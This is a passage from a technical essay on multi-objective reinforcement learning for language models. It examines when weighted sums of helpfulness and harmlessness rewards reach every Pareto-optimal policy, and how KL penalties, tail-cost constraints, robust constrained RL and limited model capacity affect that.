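This left some doubt about stationary policies, which randomise afresh in each state and are more common in modern reinforcement learning than mixtures that commit to one policy at the start. Lu, Herman and Yu report that for more than a decade researchers thought the returns of stationary policies formed irregular shapes, and distrusted weighted sums mainly for this reason. They proved that the set of achievable returns is convex when there are finitely many states and actions and rewards are discounted. Their main proof starts from a policy that is not optimal for any weights, including negative ones. Small changes to its action probabilities can move its returns in any direction, so the straight line from its returns to those of another such policy stays inside the achievable set. Because the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum,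 and they concluded that linear weighting is not the bottleneck.

Lu, Herman and Yu also gave a shorter proof from occupancy measures, whose convexity they trace to work by Kallenberg in 1983. The mathematics needed to settle the question was therefore 25 years old when the 2008 paper appeared. The disagreement was mostly about which policies to allow. Qiu and colleagues, whose own counterexample concerns deterministic policies, accept the 2023 result for policies that may randomise. Lu, Herman and Yu point out that the result also removes one of the main advantages of the Chebyshev score, because no Pareto points are left inside the hull to find with it.

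The older claim that fixed weights provably miss nonconvex parts of the front still appears in work on language models. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make it in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, citing the survey by Roijers and colleagues without mentioning its result on random policies. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites the same survey more carefully, for the claim that weighted sums recover the full front when it is convex. Lu, Wang and colleagues add that a language model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. That is true, but it doesn't determine the shape of the front, because a nonlinear function can still produce a convex set of scores.

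Their experiments do not settle it either. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and compared weights that changed during training with fixed weights. In one comparison, with weights that favoured accuracy, changing them raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0%, shortened the average response from 701 tokens to 619 and slightly improved clarity. With equal weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. These figures are averages over the best checkpoints of each run, but the paper also reports individual policies that dominate those from fixed weights. A dent cannot explain that result, because no policy dominates one that truly maximises a sum with positive weights. If changing the weights produced a dominating policy, the search with fixed weights must have stopped short of its own maximum, a problem that dynamic weights may well help with.

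### The four premises of Panacea's theorem

*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct attempt to prove convexity for language models. Its method trains a single model that takes the weights as an input, so a user can choose a trade-off after training. The paper proves that this method recovers the entire Pareto front, with either weighted sums or Chebyshev scores, assuming that the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum for every choice of weights. The proof for weighted sums also relies on each objective being an average and the policy being able to randomise, though the paper does not list these as assumptions.

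A mixture lies on the straight line between its parts because its rewards are averaged. Cassimon and colleagues distinguish users who care about the average over many runs from users who care about the outcome of each run. The mixture argument works for the first group. A developer who judges an assistant by its worst response would see no improvement in switching from C to an even mixture of A and C, because the mixture still gives C's worst answers.

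The first step of the proof requires random choice because it combines two policies into a third that follows each with a fixed probability. Language models usually allow this because they sample their responses. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt could still have a nearly convex front if it served many different prompts. Suppose there are a million equally likely prompts, each answered once. Li and colleagues' result implies that neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in the answer to only one prompt. Changing one answer moves the averages by at most a millionth of the range of possible scores, so any dents between these corners are tiny.

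The assumption about representation guarantees that the network can produce the new policy. Zhong and colleagues defend it by citing the strong representation ability of language models, and they call both of their stated assumptions easy to satisfy. This one seems harder to satisfy than they suggest, because Panacea leaves the original network fixed and trains only a small set of added parameters. Those parameters may be able to produce each of two policies but not their mixture. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing between the two models at random for each prompt, but would have to store both.

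Given these three premises, the set of average scores is convex and every Pareto point maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. This result only describes which policies exist, and the assumption about training connects it to the model the developer gets. Panacea samples different weights during training and maximises the average result. If the model fell short for more than a negligible share of the weights, that average could still rise, so training would not have reached its optimum. This is why the theorem covers "almost every" choice of weights and not all of them.

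### When the objective depends on the probabilities themselves

The theorem covers three training objectives: the RLHF reward with a KL penalty; *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate sample answers; and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhong and colleagues argue that a mixture's score on each objective is exactly the average of its parts' scores, and their proof scores the two parts separately and averages the results. But each objective depends on the probability that a policy gives to a response, so none is a plain average of fixed scores. For a mixture, that probability is a blend of its parts' probabilities. The claim of exact averaging is therefore wrong, although the conclusion about weights still holds.

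A simple example of the KL penalty has one prompt and two possible responses, each with probability 1/2 under the reference policy. A policy that always gives the same response has a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. An even mixture of the two such policies is identical to the reference policy, so its divergence is zero and its penalised score is about 0.69β higher than the average of theirs. In general, the KL divergence of a mixture never exceeds the average for its parts, so the mixture does at least as well as the average on both penalised scores. This makes the front convex, because the definition adds all dominated pairs to the achievable set.

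*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses a similar objective for language models, a weighted sum of average rewards minus one shared penalty, and allows any measure of distance from the reference policy. The argument above extends only to penalties that, like KL, are never larger for a mixture than the average penalty of its parts. It also concerns the penalised scores, H − β KL and S − β KL, while a developer may instead want the best unpenalised average rewards among all policies within a fixed KL distance of the reference. That front is convex too, because a mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it. But the β that keeps the policy at the limit can change with w, so the developer may have to adjust both.

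Supervised fine-tuning works in much the same way. A policy's score on a sample answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. If one policy gives the answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their scores are −0.11 and −2.30, which average −1.20. An even mixture of the two gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and scores −0.69. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so a mixture again scores at least as high as the average of its policies' scores, as convexity requires.

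With DPO, a mixture can do worse than the average. The DPO score depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. When the reference policy gives both the same probability and the scale factor β is 1, the score for one comparison is

log( p / (p + q) )

where p is the probability of the preferred response and q that of the rejected one. Suppose one policy has p = 0.09 and q = 0.01, and spreads the rest over other responses. Another has p = 0.1 and q = 0.9. Their scores are −0.11 and −2.30, and the average is again −1.20. The even mixture has p = 0.095 and q = 0.455, which gives −1.76. The second policy dominates the ratio because it gives these two responses far more probability in total.

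The proof works if the policies are combined differently, by multiplying their probabilities for each response, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example, the ratios of p to q are 9 and 1/9, so the combined ratio is 1 and the score is log(1/2), or −0.69. This method averages the logarithms of the ratios, and the DPO score is a concave function of that logarithm, so the combined policy never scores below the two policies' average. The front of DPO scores is therefore convex as well, provided both policies give every response some probability and the model can represent the combination. But a DPO score measures how well a policy fits a set of comparisons, so a convex front of DPO scores does not imply a convex front of average helpfulness and harmlessness.

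## Why a weight can miss its target even on a convex front

On a convex front, every Pareto point maximises the weighted sum for some w, so a suitable weight exists for any trade-off on the front. Training at that weight can still produce a different trade-off, because other policies may have the same total. For example, when the developer can mix A and C, the even mixture is a best policy at w = 0.5, but A, C and every other mixture of the two have the same total. B failed for a different reason, because no weight made it the best when the developer had to choose one of the three assistants.

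### One weight for a whole segment

Let p be the probability that a mixture follows C instead of A. Its scores are (2 + 8p, 10 − 8p), so its weighted total is

w(2 + 8p) + (1 − w)(10 − 8p) = 10 − 8w + (16w − 8)p

Only the last term depends on p. Its coefficient is negative when w is below 0.5, so A still has the highest total, and positive when w is above 0.5, so C does. At w = 0.5 the coefficient is zero, so every mixture has a total of 6. A developer who needs harmlessness of at least 6 wants p = 1/2, but training at w = 0.5 can give any harmlessness from 2 to 10.

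Lu, Herman and Yu found the same difficulty with stationary policies. Almost every weight leads to a corner of the front, where a deterministic policy is optimal. But almost all Pareto-optimal outcomes lie on the flat pieces between corners, and reaching them requires random choice. A developer seldom knows the exact weight for a flat piece, and a tiny error in it leads to a corner. Even with the exact weight, the result could be any policy on that piece. They suggest this is one reason weighted-sum algorithms find so few of the available trade-offs. Another is that most reinforcement-learning algorithms favour deterministic policies.

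Something in training other than the reward has to break such a tie. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) considers language models that earn 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one. Without a penalty term, any way of dividing the probability among correct answers is optimal. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this training. If one kind of correct solution starts out the most likely, it eventually ends up with all the probability, even though every kind earns the same reward. Training at w = 0.5 might similarly produce C from a model that starts out slightly more likely to answer than to refuse.

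The Chebyshev score avoids the tie, so it keeps an advantage even on a convex front. The mixture falls short of the ideal point (10, 10) by 8(1 − p) and 8p, so its score is the larger of 8v(1 − p) and 8(1 − v)p. As p rises, the first term falls and the second grows, so the score is lowest where they are equal, at p = v. A developer who wants C's behaviour a quarter of the time sets v = 1/4. Qiu and colleagues prefer Chebyshev scores partly because they find that weighted sums give less controllable results in some situations, even when policies may randomise.

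The jump from A to C is so abrupt because the example has a single exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness, while real prompts have different rates. Suppose a full answer to some prompt is 8 points more helpful than a refusal and d points less harmless. The best policy switches to the full answer at w = d/(8 + d), which is 0.33 for d = 4, 0.5 for d = 8 and 0.67 for d = 16. With all three kinds of prompt, the assistant's behavior changes in three steps as w increases, and with thousands of kinds it might change almost smoothly. Large jumps remain where many prompts have roughly the same exchange rate.

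### The monitoring problem

Ties can also prevent a developer from meeting minimums set on several scores. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that monitors three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2. From either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0.

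The two floors leave at most a third of the time for R0. The robot reaches that limit by choosing between its two moves with equal probability at every step, so in the long run it spends a third of its time in each region.

If we replace the floors with weights, the robot earns 1 point for each step in R0, λ₁ points for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

| Weights λ₁ and λ₂ | Best long-run behaviour | Problem |
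|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Visit R0 every second step | R1 and R2 share half the time but need two thirds |
| Unequal, with the larger at least 1 | Avoid the region with the lower weight | That region gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay out of R0 | R0 gets no time |
| Both exactly 1 | Anything | Every policy earns the same |

The right policy is optimal only when both weights are 1, but every wrong policy is also optimal at those weights, so maximising the weighted reward does not single out the right one. The weights do give the correct value for the constrained problem, but not the policy that achieves it. If the robot earns points in R1 and R2 only for time above the required third, its average total at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is the largest share of time that R0 can have.

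The desired policy is supported, as the convexity result requires, even though the example's stated conclusion is that no linear combination of rewards can induce it. The three shares of time always add up to 1, so more time in one region means less in another, and every possible division is Pareto-optimal. These divisions form a flat quadrilateral with corners at (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the numbers are the shares of R0, R1 and R2. The target, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), lies in the interior, so only equal weights support it. Equal weights also support every other division, so they cannot single out the target.

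The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why such ties are common. A weighted sum of rewards is itself a single reward, and for a single reward some deterministic policy is always optimal. If the best policy that meets a floor must choose at random, any weight that makes that policy optimal also makes a deterministic policy optimal. All outcomes on the line segment between the two policies' outcomes are then tied under that weight.

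In the post's example, an agent starts on the left or on the right, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one. On the right it earns 1 on both. The constrained reward must average at least zero. If 80% of runs start on the left, the agent should stay there 75% of the time, but if 60% start there, it should stay only a third of the time. The supporting weight on the constrained reward is 1 in both cases, because moving and staying then earn the same weighted total. Since the same weight goes with two different best policies, the weight alone cannot determine the policy.

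The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, but only the uniform strategy still breaks even if the opponent can respond to it. Likewise, every mixture of A and C ties at w = 0.5, but a developer with a floor of 6 would want to change the weight after seeing any mixture except the even one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a broad class of goals, including constrained problems, cannot be expressed as a reward that stays the same over time.

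Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by continually changing the weights while the robot operates. The weight on a region rises when the robot has spent too little time there and falls when it has spent more than enough. In their simulation, the robot's probability of staying in R1 switched between 0 and 1 without settling at 1/2, yet it spent an average of a third of its time there. The researchers first trained a policy that takes the current weights as an input, so the robot could respond to a change at once.

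A developer cannot stop this process and deploy the latest policy, because that policy on its own would miss the floors. The same is true of the usual method, which adjusts the weights and the policy together during training. In the researchers' test of that method, the policy also switched only about 8,000 practice runs after the weight on R1 passed 1. Averaging all the policies from training would give the right behaviour, but storing them all is impractical for a large network.

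### How a KL penalty breaks the ties

The KL penalty that developers usually add in RLHF also removes these ties. For a single prompt, let r_w(y) = w h(y) + (1 − w) s(y) be the weighted reward of response y. The developer maximises

Σ_y π(y) r_w(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines. Add a term c(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to enforce the total, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

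r_w(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r_w(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r_w(y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

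For any β above zero, the objective is strictly concave, so it has exactly one optimal policy, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out. If two different policies tied for best, an even mixture of them would have the average of their rewards but a penalty below the average of theirs, so it would score higher than either.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, which the reference model gives equal probability. One has A's scores, (2, 10), and the other has C's, (10, 2). Their weighted rewards differ by 16w − 8, so the probability of C's response is

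p = σ((16w − 8)/β), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the *logistic function*, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The average harmlessness is 10 − 8p.

| w | p at β = 1 | Harmlessness at β = 1 | p at β = 4 | Harmlessness at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 8.7 | 0.40 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 3.3 | 0.60 | 5.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.96 | 2.3 | 0.69 | 4.5 |

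The even mixture is now the only optimal policy at w = 0.5, and it exactly meets a floor of 6. But the outcome is still sensitive to the weight. At β = 1, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts harmlessness to 3.3, and even w = 0.51 gives about 5.7, which is below the floor. Similarly, if the reward model overrates the helpfulness of C's response by one point, training at w = 0.5 gives a harmlessness of about 5.0. Without the penalty, the same error would make C the only optimal policy.

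A larger β makes the outcome less sensitive to the weight but also narrows the range of outcomes the weight can reach. At β = 4, moving w from 0 to 1 lowers harmlessness only from about 9.0 to 3.0, so changing the weight cannot produce the safest outcomes or the most helpful ones.

A small β brings back something close to a jump. The probability of C's response rises from 10% to 90% over a range of weights about 0.27β wide. At β = 0.001, the value Bai and colleagues used, that range would be less than 0.0003 wide in this example, although their reward scores were on a different scale. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference model. It also predicts that a model unable to represent the ideal distribution will tend to concentrate on a few responses.

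The right weight also depends on the reference model. If that model gives C's response a probability of 80%, training at w = 0.5 and β = 1 leaves the probability at 80%, because the two responses earn the same reward. Harmlessness is then 3.6, below the floor of 6. To meet the floor, the developer would need w ≈ 0.41 at β = 1, or w ≈ 0.15 at β = 4. A weight that works for one model can therefore fail for its successor, even if both reward models and the desired trade-off stay the same.

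### Controlling how fast the outcome moves

Lu, Herman and Yu built a similar remedy into concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL). The algorithm adds the same bonus, αf(π(s)), to every reward, where π(s) is the set of action probabilities in state s and f is a strongly concave function. For f they chose entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. Up to a constant, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy.

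Lu, Herman and Yu prove that with the bonus added, each positive weighting has exactly one best outcome, every Pareto point of the altered problem is the best outcome for some weighting, and small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the outcome. In their two-state example, as the weights shifted gradually from one objective to the other, the outcome jumped between three corners without the bonus and moved along a curve with it.

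In tests on four simulated robots, CAPQL earned higher returns than two older algorithms based on weighted sums, and its results varied much less between training runs than those of the older algorithm adapted to continuous actions. When α was varied from 0.02 to 0.8 on a one-legged hopping robot, larger values made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance fell because the bonus had changed the problem too much. These tests measured average return over randomly chosen weights, so they do not show how closely a developer could hit a chosen trade-off.

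Even when the outcome moves continuously, it can move much faster at some weights than at others. Jiang, Huang and Chen, whose method SURF spaces weights according to distance travelled along the front, derive the speed exactly for a *bandit*, a problem with a single state and a fixed set of actions. With a KL penalty, their formula amounts to

v(w) = (1/β) √(w² + (1 − w)²) Var(h − s)

where Var(h − s) is the variance, over the policy's own choices, of the gap between the two scores. The speed refers to the penalised scores. The outcome moves fastest when the policy divides its probability between responses with very different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness. For the responses of A and C, the gap is −8 or 8, so the variance is 256p(1 − p). At β = 1 the speed is about 45 at w = 0.5 but only 0.4 at w = 0.9. Evenly spaced weights would therefore bunch policies near the ends of this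 front too.

Adding up this speed gives the fraction of the front covered at each weight, so a developer can find the weight for a chosen position, such as a quarter of the way along. In a bandit, the only unknowns are the average rewards, which the developer can estimate by trying each action many times. Jiang, Huang and Chen tested this with actions x spaced evenly between 0 and 1, average rewards of x and 1 − x⁴, and random noise in each observation. The corrected weights spread the results evenly along the front, which evenly spaced weights failed to do. The error in the estimated fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of trials, so quadrupling the trials halves the error.

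In larger problems, SURF estimates the fraction by training policies at several weights and adding up the straight-line distances between neighbouring results. It combines this estimate with its previous one, chooses new weights and continues training from the existing policies. Jiang, Huang and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of gaps between policies. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a KL penalty, evenly spaced weights made the largest gap about 17 times the smallest, while SURF reduced that ratio to 1.45.

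The proof requires that each weight have a single best outcome and that this outcome move at a speed that is never zero or infinite as the weight changes. The KL penalty makes both conditions hold for A and C. Without it, the outcome would move only at a weight of 0.5, where it would jump the full length of the segment, so no spacing of the weights would help. With it, a developer could train eleven policies spaced evenly from A to C, measure the harmlessness of each, and deploy the most helpful one that meets the floor. Neighbouring policies would differ by 0.8 points on each score, so the developer would give up less than 0.8 points of helpfulness compared with the best mixture, but would have to train eleven policies to use one.

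## Safety measures and model limits that make the front nonconvex again

The proof that language models have a convex front assumes that both scores are averages, that the policy may choose at random, and that the model can represent a mixture of any two policies it can produce. If one of these assumptions fails, the front can be nonconvex again. A policy like B may then be the best one available for a given safety floor, although no weight selects it.

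### Which safety measures keep the front convex

To sort safety measures, we can ask what happens when a developer mixes two policies. If the mixture's harmlessness is always at least the average of the two, mixtures lie on or above the straight line between their parts, so the front is convex. If it can be lower, the front can have a dent. (Helpfulness remains an ordinary average throughout.)

The share of unsafe responses is an average, because each response counts as 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The developer can also average any other score for a single response, however nonlinear. For example, averaging the squared cost of each response puts more emphasis on severe harms.

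The same is true of whole conversations. Suppose a developer counts a conversation as unsafe when its total harm passes some threshold. This rule is not a sum of per-turn scores, but *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows how to turn such a rule into an ordinary reward. The policy tracks the running totals, and after each turn it receives the change in the rule's value as reward. These changes add up to the value for the whole conversation. A language model's input already includes the earlier turns, so it may need no extra memory.

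A developer might also limit the average cost on each prompt in a test set. Each prompt then has its own safety score, and the set of achievable scores is convex for the same reason as before. But the supporting weights can differ between prompts, so a single w is generally not enough.

Another option is to take the worst average over a fixed list:

S(π) = min { S₁(π), S₂(π), …, S_K(π) }

These could be the average harmlessness scores on K kinds of prompt, or the scores from K different cost models. For a mixture that follows P with probability t and Q otherwise, each item on the list satisfies

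S_k(mixture) = t S_k(P) + (1 − t) S_k(Q) ≥ t S(P) + (1 − t) S(Q)

because no item is lower than the minimum. The inequality holds for every item, so it also holds for the lowest one. Suppose P scores 8 on questions about weapons and 2 on questions about drugs, while Q scores 2 and 8. Each has a worst score of 2, but an even mixture scores 5 on both.

| Safety measure | Harmlessness of a mixture | Front in single-turn use |
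|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe responses | Average of its parts | Convex |
| Average cost on each prompt | Average of its parts | Convex |
| Worst average over a fixed list | Average of its parts or better | Convex |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of responses | Average of its parts or worse | Can have dents |

### When only the worst responses count

A model can have a low average cost and still cause rare disasters, so a developer may prefer to look at the mean cost of the worst 5% of responses, called the *tail cost*. Suppose refusing has a reward and a cost of 0. Answering has a reward of 1, but a tenth of the answers have a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of 0. The model can't predict which answers will do harm, perhaps because that depends on what the user does with them.

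A policy that answers with probability p gives a harmful response p/10 of the time. If p is at least 1/2, harmful responses fill the whole of the worst 5%, and the tail cost is 10. If p is lower, they fill only a fraction 2p of it. The tail cost is therefore

min(10, 20p)

At p = 0.25, the mixture's tail cost is 5. The average of the two policies' tail costs, weighted by how often the mixture follows each, is 2.5, so mixing makes the tail cost worse.

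Now suppose the developer subtracts ν times the tail cost from the reward. The total is

p − ν min(10, 20p)

As p rises from 0 to 1/2, the total changes at a rate of 1 − 20ν, and from 1/2 to 1 it rises at the faster rate of 1. A function whose slope increases like this is highest at one of its ends. Always refusing gives 0 and always answering gives 1 − 10ν, so the developer gets a policy that always answers if ν is below 0.1 and one that always refuses if ν is above 0.1. At ν = 0.1 these two policies tie at 0, while p = 0.25 gives −0.25, so no way of breaking the tie would select it. A developer who instead maximises reward while capping the tail cost at 5 gets exactly p = 0.25.

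*On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* (2019) proves that a mixture's tail cost is at least the average of its parts' tail costs. The worst 5% of responses from each part together make up 5% of the mixture's responses, and their mean cost is the average of the parts' tail costs. The mixture's own worst 5% must have a mean cost at least that high.

This differs from the usual case in finance, where splitting money between two investments never makes the tail worse than the average. An investor who holds half of each gets half of each result, whereas a policy that tosses a coin gives either a whole refusal or a whole answer. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) notes that this property of tail measures helps to show that some risk-averse problems have optimal policies that don't randomise. The weighted total here also has an optimal policy that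 doesn't randomise, although only a policy that randomises can meet the limit of 5 exactly.

A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by redefining the cost. For a threshold t, consider

t + E[max(c − t, 0)] / 0.05

With t fixed, this is an ordinary average plus a constant, and its lowest value over all t is the tail cost. In the example, t = 0 gives 20p and t = 10 gives 10. If the developer uses t = 0, a limit of 5 on the tail cost becomes a limit of 0.25 on the average cost. The front is then a straight line, and at ν = 0.05 every p is tied for best, including p = 0.25.

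In a larger problem, the developer would not know the right threshold in advance. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the threshold and the weight during training, which requires finding an approximately optimal policy for each adjustment. Strong duality means that the best weight gives the correct value of the constrained problem. The paper proves a version that keeps the threshold as an extra parameter, and leaves open whether the ordinary version always holds.

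The refusing and answering policies suggest that it does not. For any ν, the highest value of p − ν(tail cost − 5) is an upper bound on the reward a policy can earn within the limit. The lowest of these bounds is 0.5, at ν = 0.1, but the best reward within the limit is 0.25, which leaves a duality gap of 0.25.

A KL penalty also changes the result. Suppose the reference model answers half the time and β = 1. The policy then answers about 73% of the time for every ν below 0.1, and about 27% of the time just above 0.1. Raising ν further lowers this rate gradually, and ν ≈ 0.105 gives p = 0.25. In general, the rate drops from σ(1/β) to σ(−1/β), where σ is the logistic function, so some weight gives p = 0.25 only if β is at least about 0.91. At β = 0.1, the policy again jumps from almost always answering to almost always refusing.

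### Uncertain users and longer conversations

For single replies, taking the worst average over a fixed list keeps the front convex because each average is linear in the reply's probabilities. In a conversation, what happens next also depends on the user, so a developer who doesn't know how users will react might judge each score by its worst average over a range of possible reactions. Researchers call this *robust* constrained reinforcement learning. The policy has a different occupancy measure (the share of time it spends on each action in each state) for each kind of user, so the usual convexity proof fails.

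*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such problems can have a duality gap. Its example has two states, which we can imagine as an assistant giving ordinary help or running a safety check. Each turn of ordinary help earns 1 point for helpfulness, and each check earns 1 point for safety. During ordinary help, the assistant can carry on or propose a check, which the user ignores with some probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After a check, the conversation returns to ordinary help. Each turn counts half as much as the one before.

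If the assistant proposes a check with probability q at every ordinary turn, its worst-case returns are

H = 1 / (0.5 + 0.1875q) and S = 0.125q / (0.5 + 0.0625q)

Helpfulness is lowest when users ignore only 25% of proposals, because checks take time away from ordinary help. Safety is lowest when they ignore 75%, so the two worst-case scores are based on different users.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with a safety floor of 1, which no policy can meet because S never exceeds 2/9. A floor of 1/9 does show the gap.

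| Policy | Worst-case helpfulness | Worst-case safety |
|---|---|---|
| Never propose a check | 2.000 | 0 |
| Always propose a check | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Propose with probability 8/17 at each ordinary turn | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| Toss a coin at the start, then never or always propose | 1.727 | 0.111 |

If the assistant decides afresh at every turn, its best policy is to propose with probability 8/17. No weight selects this policy, because at any weight either never proposing or always proposing has a higher total. The gap is about 0.027, or 1.6% of the helpfulness. If the developer knew exactly how often users ignored proposals, there would be no gap. Every turn is either ordinary help or a check, so the two returns would always add up to 2 and the front would be a straight line.

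The coin toss in the last row closes the gap, and this remedy works more generally. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) proves that strong duality holds if the developer can draw a policy at random at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. The proof requires that some policy meet every constraint with room to spare. Ma and colleagues object that drawing one policy per episode changes the problem, because constrained reinforcement learning usually allows policies that randomise at each step.

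That objection seems less important for language models, which read the conversation so far before each reply. An assistant could propose a check on the first turn half the time, then repeat that first choice on every later ordinary turn. This gives the same returns as the coin toss. If the first reply did not reveal the choice, the developer could record it in a hidden instruction. Training would still have to produce this consistency, and if a model chose at random again on each turn, its returns could fall in the gap.

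Finding the best policy for a given weight is also harder in robust problems. Each score has its own worst-case user, so the weighted sum is no longer a single reward in a single environment. Zhang and colleagues prove that standard methods that repeatedly pick the action that looks best in each state cannot solve such problems in general. They give an efficient method for one kind of uncertainty.

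Ma and colleagues avoid weights. When the policy violates a constraint, their algorithm updates the policy to reduce the violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward, and it keeps the best policy found that satisfies the constraints. In a grid world where the ground could turn out to be slippery, it learned a longer and safer route, while a similar algorithm that ignored the uncertainty learned the shortest one. Both papers tested their methods on small control problems, so the size of the gap in real conversations is unknown.

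### Fixed answers to many prompts

Some developers may not want random answers. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* points out that randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which can be hard to justify to practitioners. Fixed answers are also easier to test, because one trial per prompt shows what every user will get.

Qiu and colleagues showed, though, that weighted sums can miss some Pareto-optimal policies when random choice isn't allowed. This matters less for an assistant that answers many prompts, because any dents in the front of its average scores become tiny, as in the earlier example with a million prompts.

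To see how fast the dents shrink, suppose every prompt has three possible replies, with the scores of A, B and C. With a single prompt, B lies half a point below the line from A to C on both scores. With two equally common prompts, the assistant can give A's reply to one and C's to the other, which averages (6, 6) and dominates giving B's reply to both. Giving A's reply to one and B's to the other still leaves a dent, because the average of (3.5, 8) is not optimal under any weight, but it is only a quarter of a point below the line on both scores. With N equally common prompts, the dents are 0.5/N deep.

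The general result behind this is the *Shapley–Folkman lemma*, which economists use to show that large markets behave almost as if everyone's preferences were convex. For two scores, it implies that a policy that randomises on at most two prompts can match any averages reached by randomising on every prompt. The developer can then replace the random choice on each of those two prompts with the safest of its possible replies, so harmlessness does not fall. If there are 1,000 equally common prompts whose replies differ by at most 8 points in helpfulness, average helpfulness falls by at most 0.016 points. Each additional score adds one more prompt that may need random choice.

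This argument works only if no single prompt makes up much of the traffic. If one prompt accounted for a fifth of all requests, a dent in that prompt's front could lower the overall averages by up to a fifth of the dent's depth. An assistant built for one narrow task might have traffic this concentrated.

The argument also fails if the developer checks safety prompt by prompt. Suppose harmlessness must be at least 6 on every prompt. The best fixed answer is then B's reply to every prompt, which no weight selects. An even mixture of A's and C's replies would score better on average, but half the users would get C's reply, and the developer may have set a floor for each prompt to prevent that.

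### Models too small to mix

Even if the developer allows random answers, the model has to be able to represent the right mixture. Suppose a request has two parts. The assistant helps only if it answers both, but it does harm if it answers even one. A very limited model can't make its second reply depend on its first, so it answers each part with the same probability p. It is helpful with probability p² and harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². At p = 1/2, it helps a quarter of the time and does harm three quarters of the time. A model that remembered its first reply could answer both parts half the time and refuse both otherwise, so it would help half the time and do harm half the time.

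If the limited model is trained with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on avoiding harm, its total is

wp² − (1 − w)(2p − p²) = p² − 2(1 − w)p

The weighted total is convex in p, so it is always highest at p = 0 or p = 1. Every policy in between is Pareto-optimal among those the model can represent, but no weight selects any of them.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) shows when this happens in a simple neural network. The network makes k predictions from the same input. It first reduces the input to q numbers, then computes each prediction as its own weighted sum of those numbers. If q is at least k, the network can make all the predictions as well as any linear model could. If q is smaller, the predictions have to share too few numbers, so improving one can make another worse.

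When q = 1, weighted sums reach the whole front if the researcher can reverse the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions so that no two are negatively correlated. Otherwise, weighted sums miss some Pareto points. Hu and colleagues prove this under two technical assumptions about the front, which they don't need when there are three tasks. They find a similar condition for q = k − 1.

With two tasks, reversing one sign is always enough, so a network of this kind trained only on helpfulness and harmlessness would have no such dents. The problem could begin when the developer added a third goal, such as honesty, and it quickly becomes more likely with further goals. If the ideal predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the condition for q = 1 holds with probability 2^(−O(k²)) for k tasks.

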